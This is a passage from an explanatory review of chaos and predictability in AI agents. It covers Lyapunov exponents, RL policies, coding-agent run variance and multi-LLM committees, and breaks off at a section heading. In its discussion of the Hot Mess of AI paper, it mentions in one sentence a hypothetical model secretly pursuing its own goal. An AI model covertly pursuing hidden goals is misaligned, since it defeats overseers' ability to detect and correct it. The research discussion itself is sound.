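For rules that change at random from step to step, Boffetta and colleagues give an approximate formula for the information needed per step to specify a trajectory. It is the entropy of the random draws plus, if positive, the Lyapunov exponent for trajectories that share the same draws. A draw between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the chaotic doubling map requires one bit per step. A single uncertain token can therefore add about as much uncertainty as a step of the doubling map, but measuring the initial state more precisely reduces only the uncertainty due to chaos.

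Once two runs have split, it is less clear what sharing a seed means. If one run has written an extra word, the 500th random number is used at a different point in the argument. An experimenter could instead tie each random number to the text before it, so that runs share a draw only when they share the text. *Lyapunov exponents of stochastic systems* (2015) describes a similar ambiguity for moving particles, where "the same noise" can mean the same kick at the same time or the same kick at the same time and place. The two meanings give different distributions of exponents even for simple random motion, and nobody can tell them apart by watching a single particle.

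The seed also does not control the rest of the closed loop, such as the replies of users and tools. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, measure the total effect of these sources. They start two independent runs from the same state and compare their actions at each step. The disagreement d is 0 if the actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The score for a state s is

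U(s, s) = E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …],

where E is the average over pairs of runs and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. A deterministic system would always score zero. If the average disagreement is 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.9, the score is 1 out of a possible 10.

The researchers trained a network to estimate the score, then rewarded agents for keeping it low. This reduced the variation in performance between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50.5 percent. Some of the variation therefore comes from the policy, and developers can remove it through training. However, a more consistent agent is not necessarily a better one, since it can fail in the same way every time.

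### Memory, updates and runs that end

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so agent software has to drop or summarise older text during a long run. If two runs differ only in that older text, the difference can disappear with it. Jaca and colleagues compare language models to delay systems, in which the next state depends on a stretch of the past. To predict such a system, a forecaster must know everything in the window, not just the latest token or hidden state.

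Many agents also keep notes or files outside the context window. Suppose two runs save different phone numbers for the same customer and do not open the file again for 10,000 steps. Their actions may be identical during that time, so the measured growth rate of the difference would be zero. Then both agents call the customer, and one reaches the wrong person. Comparing the two files would have revealed the problem before the call, but the average growth rate would not.

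The rule itself can also change. A provider may release a new version of the model, an operator may edit the agent's instructions, or the agent may keep training on its own experience, which changes its weights (the adjustable numbers in its network). If a known procedure updates the weights, a forecaster can treat them as part of the state, and the enlarged system again follows a fixed rule. If people decide when to update and what to change, the forecaster has to predict those decisions too, and perfect knowledge of the agent's present state would not help with that.

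Finally, the Lyapunov exponent is an average over unlimited time, but most agents stop when they finish the task or run out of budget. If a run is short enough, growth that would matter over a longer time has no effect. In the branching model, for example, 82 percent of pairs are still identical when a 200-token run ends. A temporary burst of growth can also matter a great deal, even in a system whose long-run exponent is negative.

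### Loops that settle down

Some language-model loops bring texts closer to a few fixed forms. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase a text and then keep paraphrasing their own output, for 15 rounds in all. The models soon began to alternate between two versions, even though an enormous number of paraphrases were possible. In one sentence about the US Senate, the filibuster was a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

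Wang and colleagues measured this with edit distance, the share of a text that has to change to turn it into another. They averaged the distance between versions two rounds apart and subtracted it from 1, so a perfect two-round cycle scores 1. For English sentences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, GPT-4o 0.81, and Llama3-70B, the least regular model, 0.60. Even Llama3-70B showed a strong tendency to return, since its versions two rounds apart differed by an average of 0.40, while a single ordinary paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68.

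The cycle was hard to break. It continued when the researchers raised the temperature, switched between four prompts or alternated between four models. Replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. When the model also saw the previous version and had to avoid it, the cycle lengthened from two rounds to three. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to paraphrasing being reversible, meaning that the original is also a good paraphrase of its paraphrase. They found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth. Their procedure probably strengthened the effect, because they generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

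Language models also tend to converge when they repeatedly change a computer program. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, whether or not it was an improvement. They ran 150 such chains, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. To check whether the changes were more than cosmetic, they also reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps the structure of loops and conditions but ignores details such as "left" or "right". In 87 percent of the chains, more than 93 percent of the changes produced a skeleton that had already appeared. A traditional method that replaces random pieces of the program did not converge in this way, so the convergence comes from the language model and the procedure around it.

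Whether a loop settles depends on its instruction. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model for 50 rounds on a sentence about music. When told to make the sentence slightly more fluent, the model produced successive sentences with an average similarity above 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the same, and the text settled into a narrow range of meanings. When told to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, the model produced sentences with an average similarity below 0.5, and the text never settled. The experiment used a single starting sentence, a temperature of 0.8 and no fixed seed, so it cannot show whether the second loop did not settle because of sampling, sensitivity to small differences or the instruction to keep changing the meaning.

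None of these experiments measured what happens to two nearly identical runs, which is what a Lyapunov exponent describes. They still matter for forecasting, because runs that keep alternating between the same two texts can drift only slightly apart. Even if two such runs stay out of step forever, a forecaster who knows both texts can guess which one comes next and be right half the time. An agent working on a task is less confined to a few texts, because it receives new observations from outside at every step.

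### The edge of chaos inside the network

Some researchers look for chaos inside the network, where the numbers are nearly continuous. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) studies networks that apply the same attention layer repeatedly to the same set of numbers, mainly to solve Sudoku puzzles. These networks are much closer to the systems of classical chaos theory than text generation is, because the rule stays the same on every pass.

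The networks that solved the puzzles well had Lyapunov exponents close to zero. Physicists call this region the edge of chaos, where differences neither shrink nor grow quickly, so information can persist over many passes. The largest exponent in successful networks was slightly positive, about 0.1 per pass, so a small difference grows about fivefold over the 16 passes used in training. Normalization kept the exponents near zero. Tomihari and Karakida also tested networks designed so that each update lowers a quantity called an energy, which forces the state to settle. These networks had negative exponents and were less accurate.

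Exponents near zero were associated with good performance, but the results do not show that one causes the other. The networks also lacked several parts of ordinary language models, including feed-forward blocks and the mask that stops a token from using later tokens. Most language models pass each token once through a stack of different layers, so an exponent for repeated passes through one layer does not give a forecast horizon for the text.

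In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that language models are chaotic systems. They define a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" as the logarithm of the growth of a small change between two layers, divided by the number of layers between them. They acknowledge that each layer applies a different rule and that the number of layers is finite, so this is not a Lyapunov exponent in the usual sense. They also define a version for text generation but report no measured values for it.

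Their layer experiment changed one number in the hidden state of a 40-layer model as it processed the sentence "Cats are animals". The change mostly shrank in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones. But the hidden state also grew, by about 8 percent per layer through most of the network, so a change that stayed in proportion to it would count as growing, even though the next normalization step cancels that growth. Jaca and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in two other models.

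Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5 percent of the numbers in every layer's output to zero. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 percent, which they interpret as sensitivity to initial conditions. But this intervention alters the rule at every layer, not just the starting state, so the experiment shows that the model is fragile under this kind of damage without showing that it is chaotic.

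### Undecidability is a separate limit

Mathematical logic also limits prediction, even for a forecaster who knows the present exactly. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. In 1931 Kurt Gödel had proved that in any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved.

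In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) tries to connect this limit to chaos. The central proposition is that a consistent reasoning system cannot compute, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead the agent that contains it can predict. Ganguly requires the agent to verify its forecasts for every starting state and every length of time, which no finite simulation can do because errors grow exponentially. The agent's model of the world also includes the agent itself, so the check becomes a statement about the agent's own reasoning. Ganguly then appeals to Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

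The theorems of Gödel and Turing are proved, and the horizon formula is a standard result, but Ganguly gives only a proof sketch for the proposition that combines them. He calls it "a structural limitation rather than a complete computability-theoretic proof". The sketch does not show that computing the horizon would require the agent to prove its own consistency or solve Turing's problem. Neither is required in simple cases such as the doubling map, whose horizon anyone can calculate, and Ganguly's paper contains a formula for the horizon when the exponent and the initial error are known. At most, the proposition could show that no single method works for every environment. Ganguly also suggests that errors in long chains of reasoning by language models may reflect such limits, but calls this link "illustrative rather than empirical".

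Even a complete proof of undecidability would not establish after how many steps a forecast of an agent fails. Undecidability concerns questions with no time limit, such as whether a program will ever delete a certain file. Anyone with an exact copy of a deterministic program and its inputs can find out whether it will delete the file within 1,000 steps by running it. Chaos, by contrast, limits forecasts even over a fixed number of steps.

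## One agent acting in an environment

A policy can make a stable environment chaotic, or an unstable one stable. Let s(t) be the state of the environment at step t, π the agent's policy, and f the rule by which the environment responds to an action. If the agent observes the whole state, the closed loop is

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t))).

A small difference in the state affects the next state in two ways. It carries over through the environment, and it also changes the action, because the policy reacts to what it observes. If the state and the action a are single numbers, each step multiplies a small difference by

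∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a) · π′(s).

The term ∂f/∂s is the environment's own effect on the difference. The other term is how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the state, π′(s), times how strongly the environment responds to a change in the action.

Suppose an environment halves its state at each step and then adds the action, so f(s, a) = s/2 + a. If the agent does nothing, the difference between any two runs halves at each step, the Lyapunov exponent is −ln 2, and all runs converge to zero. If the policy instead chooses a = (2s mod 1) − s/2, the s/2 terms cancel and the closed loop becomes the doubling map, s → 2s mod 1, with an exponent of +ln 2. At s = 0.3, the policy outputs 0.45 and the next state is 0.6.

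An agent can also stabilize an unstable environment. In the environment f(s, a) = 2s + a, differences between states double at each step when the agent does nothing, but halve under the policy a = −1.5s. The Lyapunov exponent therefore depends on both the agent and the environment, and we can't calculate it from either one alone.

### Trained policies that balance, walk and run

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured such exponents for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a training program adjusts its policy to earn more reward. They used seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged figure stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah-like figure run. The simulators contain no randomness. For each task, they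 trained three policies with each of three methods, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3.

To estimate the exponents, the researchers shifted the state by 10^-4 in each direction and followed the shifted copies for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps they scaled the differences between the copies and the original back down, to keep them smaller than the range of motion. They repeated this from 20 starting states.

When the agent took no action, the largest exponent was zero in every task, so small differences neither grew nor shrank exponentially. With SAC and TD3, it was negative in the three point-mass and pole tasks. In the four standing, walking and running tasks, all three methods gave positive exponents. The sum of all the exponents was negative in these four tasks, so a small cloud of states shrinks in volume even as it stretches, as on Lorenz's attractor. In one example, Young and Pugeault tilted the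 walking figure's torso by at most 0.0005 degrees. The runs separated after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably.

Dreamer V3 gave small positive exponents even in the three simple tasks. The cart and pole kept moving irregularly within a region that earns high reward, without settling at one point. But Young and Pugeault found a negative exponent for the rewards in these tasks, which means the rewards converged. A forecaster could therefore predict roughly how much reward the agent would collect, even without being able to predict where the cart would be at step 900. In the standing, walking and running tasks, the rewards diverged too.

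Young and Pugeault then tried to train the chaos away. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and uses it to imagine what will happen next. They had it imagine three futures from the same state and added the variance among them to the quantity that training minimises. The policy therefore pays a penalty for actions after which the imagined futures spread apart. The results for the seven tasks were as follows, where the highest possible reward is 1,000:

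| Task | Exponent per step | Exponent with penalty | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Balance pole | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Swing pole up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

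The exponent fell in six tasks and rose in one, but it became negative only for the point mass. It fell most in the standing task, where a difference of 10^-4 takes about 41 steps to reach 0.1 without the penalty and about 106 with it, by the horizon formula. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

A smaller exponent did not always make the agent more robust. When Young and Pugeault added random noise to every observation, the penalty improved the reward in four of six tasks. The reward did not improve in the standing task, where the exponent had fallen most, but it did improve in the pole swing-up task, where the exponent had risen. The exponent measures what happens after one tiny shift, whereas this test added noticeable noise at every step.

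### When total reward becomes fractal

Sensitivity of this kind also affects training. Most reinforcement learning maximises a discounted total of the rewards r(t),

J = r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …,

where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight every 69 steps. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, showed that J can be a fractal function of the policy's parameters, meaning that its graph stays jagged however closely one zooms in. This can happen even if nothing in the agent or the environment is random.

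The reason is a race between the growth of differences and the discount. Suppose a small change to the policy or the state creates a difference δ. After t steps, the difference is about δe^(λt), and it changes the reward at that step by a similar amount. Discounting multiplies this change by γ^t, so it contributes about

δe^((λ + ln γ)t)

to J. If λ is below −ln γ, these contributions shrink over time, and their sum is proportional to δ. Halving the change to the policy then halves its effect on J.

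If λ is above −ln γ, the contributions grow until the difference is as large as the attractor, which takes about T = (1/λ) ln(1/δ) steps if the attractor has a size of about 1. By then, the discount has reduced the weight of the reward to γ^T, which equals δ^α with α = −ln γ/λ, so the effect on J can be roughly as large as δ^α. The smaller α is, which is called the Hölder exponent, the rougher J can be.

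For γ = 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01, so J can become fractal when small differences double in fewer than 69 steps. All of Dreamer V3's exponents in the table are above this threshold when it trains without the penalty. For walking, α is 0.062, so a change to the policy would have to be about 70,000 times smaller to halve its possible effect on J.

Crossing the threshold does not make the total reward J jagged in every task, because the reward may not depend on the part of the state that diverges. If every state earned the same reward, for example, J would be constant no matter how chaotic the motion was. In the pole tasks, Dreamer V3's states diverged but its rewards converged. Where J is fractal, it has no well-defined slope, which is a problem for the usual training methods because they estimate the slope and take a small step uphill.

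In a 2024 follow-up, Wang, Herbert and Gao showed that a policy with random actions averages J over nearby possibilities, which smooths out J's finest irregularities (summarised in Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026, *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*). This helps to explain why training often works even on chaotic tasks, though the smoothing can also change which policy looks best.

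Rudd-Jones and colleagues compare how single totals and their distribution depend on the starting state. Let K be the largest factor by which one step of the closed loop can stretch a difference. The total reward over T steps can then change, per unit of starting difference, by at most a constant times

1 + γK + (γK)² + … + (γK)^(T−1).

With K = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, this sum is about 57,000 after 100 steps. But if the probabilities of the next state vary smoothly enough with the present state, the bound for the whole distribution of totals doesn't grow with the length of the run. It is the same constant times 1/(1 − γK_P), where K_P measures how fast those probabilities change with the present state. With K_P = 0.9 and the same γ, the factor is about 9. The average total then also varies smoothly, because it depends only on the distribution.

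Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the condition γK_P < 1 fails in a fully observed deterministic chaotic system, where K_P equals K. They argue that noise and imperfect sensors usually make the transitions smooth enough in practice. However, adding noise from the same distribution to every next state would not be enough, because they measure the distance between two distributions as the average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other. If two nearby starting states lead to next states twice as far apart, the distributions of the noisy next states are also twice as far apart as the starting states.

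### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Most studies of language-model agents run the same agent on the same task many times and compare the runs, because these agents have no state that a researcher can shift by one ten-thousandth.

The largest of these, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Automatic tests check whether the agent has solved each problem. The researchers combined three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran each combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend.

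The share of the 500 problems that an unchanged agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run of each agent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

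Results on individual problems were much less predictable than the overall score. DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for coding, solved 34.4 percent of problems per attempt with one of the scaffolds. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent of the problems at least once but only 15.5 percent all five times. It therefore solved about 37 percent of the problems in some attempts and failed them in others.

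If the problem alone decided the outcome, the agent would solve the same 34.4 percent of problems every time, and all three figures would be equal. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent 34.4 percent chance of success, the agent would solve 88 percent at least once in five attempts and 0.5 percent all five times. The real agent is between these extremes, so knowing the problem helps a forecaster but often isn't enough to predict the outcome. Devstral-2, a stronger model, was somewhat more consistent when run with the other scaffold. It solved 63.5 percent per attempt, 76.2 percent at least once in five and 49.1 percent all five times.

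Chance on individual problems is enough to explain the spread in DeepSWE-preview's scores. If the agent had an independent 34.4 percent chance of solving each of the 500 problems, the standard deviation of its score would be about 2.1 percentage points, which is more than the 1.5 points observed.

The texts split very early. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first-divergence time was 5 tokens at temperature 1 and 56 tokens at temperature zero, where rounding and variation in the tools' responses can still separate the runs. Despite the later split, the spread in scores was no smaller at temperature zero for any of the six combinations, and for the base model Qwen3-32B with one scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The first-divergence time of the text is therefore a poor predictor of how much the results will vary.

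Bjarnason and colleagues also describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, in which the task was to change how Django, a web framework, steps through the pages of a long list. The runs matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

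The researchers call this a butterfly effect, but one pair of runs cannot show that token 94 decided the outcome, because the runs could also have differed at many later points. Testing this would require restarting the agent many times from just after each version of the sentence and comparing how often it succeeds.

### When the outcome of a run is decided

Many differences in wording do not change what an agent does, so *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared actions instead of tokens. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions required combining facts from several encyclopedia passages, and the agent could only search for titles, retrieve a passage or give its answer.

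In ten runs on the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Mehta also measured how often two runs took the same action at a given step. Llama's rate fell from 0.38 at the first step to 0.27 at the second and 0.13 at the third, while Claude's was still 0.74 at the second.

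By another count in the same paper, Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5 percent of questions, compared with 4 to 6 percent for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was far less consistent than the other two by both counts, but the counts probably define a matching action differently, because Claude's average agreement could not be as low as 0.74 if its runs had diverged on so few questions.

In a smaller test at temperature zero, with 20 questions run five times each, Claude and Gemini took the same actions in every run of a given question, while Llama still averaged 2.3 different action sequences per question.

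The differences between models persisted in longer tasks. Mehta ran the four models on 50 problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, five times each, and divided the standard deviation of the number of steps by its mean. Claude varied least, at 17.7 percent, followed by GPT-5 at 30.3, Gemini at 46.8 and Llama at 68.9. The length of the runs does not explain this order. Claude averaged 53 steps and GPT-5 only 10.5, so if every model were equally likely to change direction at each step, Claude should have been less consistent than GPT-5.

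Early disagreement between runs was a weak predictor of whether the agent would succeed. Mehta tested this with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agreement at the second step scored between 0.49 and 0.60. Agreement among the final answers predicted success better, and the best measures of consistency over whole runs scored between 0.62 and 0.78. Consistency and success are linked partly because hard questions produce both more errors and more varied runs. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, a link between consistent actions and correct answers remained for three of the four models but not for Claude.

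Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for the point at which successful and failed runs begin to differ. Lee used about 7,000 published runs in which 22 models attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times each. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of all successful runs, leaving out runs by related models, and measured how closely each new run matched the list.

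Successful runs matched the tool list slightly better than failed runs of the same model on the same task, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was not statistically significant at 10, 25 or 50 percent of the run, but it was at 75 percent. Runs that began with a less common tool succeeded about as often as the others. The tool list is a crude measure and would miss any early differences in how the agent used a tool. Still, these findings and Mehta's result count against the idea that the first few steps usually decide the outcome.

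Lee also found that one deviation makes another more likely. After a call to a tool that is not on the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list than after a call to a listed tool. If each call depends only on the one before, this effect fades quickly, from 22.7 points one call later to 5.2 points after two calls (0.227²) and 1.2 points after three. The reinforcement that Lee measured is therefore not exponential growth, although an unusual call can still do lasting damage, for example by overwriting a file.

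Lee interprets the deviations as a cause of failure because the comparison holds the model and the task fixed, but it doesn't control for what happens during the run. An agent that has already made a mistake may use unusual tools to repair it, in which case the deviation is a result of the mistake.

Other evidence suggests that the outcomes of many runs are settled well before the runs end. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 runs per task from three models and kept the tasks on which a model both succeeded and failed. They converted each action and response from the environment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a predictor on runs in this form. At a strict confidence threshold, the predictor could stop 45 percent of customer service runs early, with 84 percent of those outcomes predicted correctly and 20 percent of all steps saved.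 In tasks that call software functions, it could stop 37 percent of runs early, with 90 percent predicted correctly and 16 percent of steps saved. If the stopped runs were of average length, it predicted their outcomes a little past the halfway point.

In Gill and colleagues' third benchmark, an agent plays a doctor who interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and finally names a diagnosis. Predictions made during the run were close to guessing. For 200 runs per model, Gill and colleagues took the full history up to the final turn and had the model produce the diagnosis ten more times.

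| Model | All ten diagnoses right or all wrong | Between 20 and 80 percent right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% of runs | 34% of runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For the first three models, a substantial share of outcomes depended on random draws in the last turn. The history before that turn was identical, so no earlier difference had to grow to change the outcome. GPT-5.6-Terra reached nearly the same conclusion every time from the same interview, so this kind of unpredictability is not inherent in the task. The test covers only the last turn, and GPT-5.6-Terra could still conduct different interviews from one run to the next.

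### Bias and variance in longer runs

An agent that fails in the same way every time is easier to forecast than one that fails in many ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between these two kinds of failure. Their study came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. It splits a model's average error over many attempts at the same task into two parts:

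error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the results around their average. The researchers call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a coding agent passes a certain test in 80 percent of its runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, with 1 as the target, the average squared error is 0.2. The average result is 0.8, so the bias is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average squared error, or 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

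Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, questions about the models' own attitudes to safety, and SWE-Bench problems. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, measured by reasoning length for science questions and by number of actions for SWE-Bench. Error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The difficulty of the question therefore can't explain the difference. Length may not be the cause either, because a model that becomes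 confused in one attempt may both reason longer and answer more erratically.

The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks became larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

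Averaging E answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to 1/E, as statistical theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world can rarely use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Within days, RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the study's measure of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model that almost never errs can score close to 1 for incoherence if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. He also argued that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments, and that none of them justifies conclusions about superintelligent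 systems.

The coding example supports the point about the definition. For a single test that an agent passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is simply p. An agent that improves from passing 10 percent of the time to 90 percent becomes nine times as "incoherent" on that test, although it fails far less often. The measure describes the remaining failures, not how many there are. The objection is weaker for the comparison of longer and shorter answers, because their accuracy was about the same.

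Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post and revised it to state that the measure concerns only the share of error due to variance. He defended the rest, calling the effect of length "extremely robust" and saying that the effect of size is complicated but shows at least that larger models do not reliably become more consistent in their errors. He added that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. In another reply, in the comments on RobertM's post, the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", which the revised paper replaces with "error-incoherence".

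Two further critiques concern causes. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's main experiment cannot support its conclusion, because it groups questions by how long the models reasoned on average. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

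Mehta's results also suggest that models differ in how many of their errors occur when they behave consistently. About 61 percent of Claude's errors came on questions where it took nearly the same actions every time, compared with 25 percent of Llama's. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points, because voting cannot correct an error that most runs share.

Hägele and colleagues did not test why variance grows with length, but they point out that it normally accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. This can happen without chaos. If each step adds an independent random error of the same size, the variance after 200 steps is twice the variance after 100. In a chaotic loop with an exponent of 0.01 per step, the variance from a small initial error would grow about sevenfold over the same interval, unless it reached the size of the attractor first.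 A rising share of variance is compatible with either process. So are the results of the other comparisons between repeated runs of language-model agents, which measure how far runs spread without starting from a known difference.

To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to control the starting difference, as Young and Pugeault did. The researcher could save an exact copy of an agent's text and files partway through a task, change one word in a test report, and continue both copies with the same random numbers and a fixed order of addition. Unchanged pairs would serve as controls. Comparing the files after 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, over many pairs and several sizes of change, would show whether differences multiply, add up, jump or disappear. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai replayed their committee of models in this way, but the committee had no environment beyond its shared transcript. A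 code repository is easy to copy exactly, but testing an agent that deals with a live website or a customer would require a simulation of that environment.

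## Groups of language models that deliberate

When several language models discuss a question, each model reads the others' messages before it replies. Each message can therefore influence later ones, even if nothing outside the group changes. The other models can ignore or correct an unusual remark, or it can alter their next messages and change the rest of the discussion.

Chaos concerns the distance between two runs of a group, not the disagreement among its members within a run. A committee that always reaches unanimous agreement is still unpredictable if it agrees on a different option in each run.

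### Averaging and tipping

In a standard model of group opinion, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its own opinion and those it hears. The weights are fixed, never negative, and add up to 1. Suppose two agents rate an option at 0.2 and 0.8, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other. Their ratings become 0.35 and 0.65, so the gap halves, and it halves again in every later round. If a second run starts at 0.21 and 0.81, its ratings stay exactly 0.01 above those of the first run. Differences between runs follow the same averaging rule as the opinions. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the largest difference can never grow, and a group that follows this rule can't be chaotic.

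A group enlarges differences between runs if its members react to one another more strongly than they would by averaging their views. Suppose every agent backs whichever of two options is ahead. If average support for the first option is 0.51 in one run and 0.49 in another, it will be 1 and 0 a round later. The difference grows fiftyfold in that round and then stops growing, because neither run changes again. Such a group has two attractors, and a forecaster can predict the result unless support starts very close to one half. In a chaotic group, small differences would keep growing and the discussion would never settle.

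*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes real debates between language models in similar terms, using a physics model of magnets. When sampling noise is low, agents that are slightly biased and tend to conform become locked into a biased group norm.

### Twenty runs of the same committee

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, measured the distance between runs directly. They gave committees of five agents 12 policy questions, most with three options, on subjects from immigration to the release of AI models. Over 20 rounds, each agent wrote arguments of up to 110 words and stated its preferences as three numbers that add up to 1. Before each turn, the agent saw the last 15 arguments and a table of everyone's latest preferences. At the end, the agents voted privately, and the majority decided the outcome.

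The researchers aimed to run each committee 20 times with identical prompts. In the main tests they set the temperature to zero, but the models ran on commercial servers, which don't always return the same answer to the same prompt. When the researchers sent one prompt to GPT-4.1-mini 20 times, the text and the stated preferences varied in about 40 to 50 percent of trials. The differences between runs therefore came from the servers, and the researchers didn't control the size of the initial difference.

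The researchers averaged the five agents' preferences in each round of each run. D(t) is the distance between two runs' averages in round t, averaged over all pairs of runs. If the average preferences are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in one run and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) in another, the distance is about 0.14. The divergence index is the slope of a straight line fitted to ln D(t) over rounds 3 to 20.

The researchers compared committees that used GPT-4.1-mini throughout with committees that mixed five models from four companies. They also compared agents without roles to agents with the roles of chair and of specialists in welfare, rights, equity and security. For a question about health coverage, the results were:

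| Committee | Divergence index per round | Implied growth of D over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5-fold |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 2.5-fold |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0-fold |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 2.4-fold |

Roles and mixed models each raised the index, but combining them gave a lower value than mixed models alone. In the single-model committees, roles raised the index for six of the 12 questions and lowered it for the other six, though the average rose from about 0.025 to 0.037.

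On a question about immigration, 9 of 20 runs of the single-model committee with roles ended in a decision other than the most common one. Without roles, a majority formed in the first round and all 20 runs reached the same decision.

### Whether the distance grows exponentially

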